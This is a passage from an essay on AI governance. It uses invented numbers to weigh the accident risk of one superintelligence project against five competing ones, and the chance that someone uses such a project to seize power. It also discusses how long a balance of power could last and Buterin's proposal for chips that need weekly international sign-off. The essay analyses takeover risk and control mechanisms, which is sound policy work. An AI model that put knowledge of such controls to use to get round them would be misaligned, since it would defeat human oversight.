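A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the dangers of distribution compare with those of concentration. Suppose that any single accident with a superintelligence is decisive and all the risks are independent. A single project has a 5% chance of an accident and a 20% chance that somebody uses it to seize power. Five projects each have the same 5% chance of an accident, but they check one another, so the overall chance of a seizure is only 4%.

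The single project avoids both dangers with probability 0.95 × 0.80, so it fails 24% of the time. The five projects avoid both with probability 0.95⁵ × 0.96, so they fail 25.7% of the time. If the chance of an accident is 3% per project instead of 5%, the five projects are less likely to fail than the single one.

| Accident risk per project | One project fails | Five projects fail |
|---|---|---|
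| 5% | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| 3% | 22.4% | 17.6% |

Having five projects cuts the risk of a seizure by 16 percentage points in both rows, but any of the five could have an accident. If each project has a 5% risk, the total risk of an accident rises from 5% to 22.6%, which slightly outweighs the benefit. At 3% per project, it rises from 3% to 14.1%, which is well below the benefit. The two arrangements are equally risky at about 4.5% per project. Better safety methods therefore strengthen the case for distribution, because they reduce the total accident risk more with five projects than with one.

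Racing could easily reverse the ranking again. Suppose a single project would have a 3% accident risk because it has no competitors, but competition makes each of five projects less careful. The five lose their advantage once the risk for each reaches about 4.2%. At 6%, they fail 29.5% of the time.

Shared flaws can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on how many projects must fail to cause one. If all five projects use the same design and either all have an accident or none does, the total accident risk at 5% per project is just 5%, and the overall chance of failure is only 8.8%. Shared flaws look good here because the calculation treats a single accident as fatal, so it makes no difference if the other projects fail too. But if any one working system could contain the damage, disaster would require all five to fail, which would happen about three times in ten million with independent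 flaws and 5% of the time with a shared flaw.

The most important question is therefore whether the other four projects could survive and contain an accident at one of them. Buterin's defences would help them do so, though a very fast takeoff would make it harder. The calculation also treats a seizure of power and an accident as equally bad, but an accident that killed everyone would be worse than most dictatorships.

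### Whether distribution can last

Even if several powers avoided all these failures for a while, one might eventually win. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that democratic and decentralized societies do best when defence is easy. Switzerland, for example, could leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest.

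A balance of power is also less likely to survive the longer it has to last, while a single winner could lock in its rule. If the chance of one actor taking over is 2% a year, the balance has an even chance of lasting 34 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century, and it would almost certainly end at some point.

But the risk could fall over time. If it began at 2% a year and halved every decade, the balance would have about a two in three chance of lasting indefinitely. Distributed power can therefore be stable if the powers use their first years to make a takeover steadily harder, for example by improving their defences. It would also help if growth slowed as AI neared its limits, because a lead of a few months would then be worth much less.

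A binding agreement could reduce the risk faster. Bostrom thinks that only strong global governance could reliably prevent wars in a world where striking first gives an advantage, since even perfect policing within each country wouldn't stop governments from attacking each other. Such an agreement would be a step towards a singleton, as it would create a single authority over some matters. Kokotajlo wants international control of AI and admits that this would be "one hegemon", but only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. A commenter replied that the Security Council shows why such a treaty is unlikely, because its five permanent members can veto anything that threatens them or their allies.

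Buterin proposes a narrower mechanism, a component in every industrial AI chip that would let it run only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, signed their approval each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running. He would use this only in an emergency, to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

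The design fits a world of several powers well, because no country could use it to get ahead. But any of the three bodies could stop all the chips by refusing to sign, or demand something in return for its signature. A country could also build chips without the component, so inspectors would still have to watch the factories. As with a joint project, governments would be most likely to agree while the leading powers are still closely matched.
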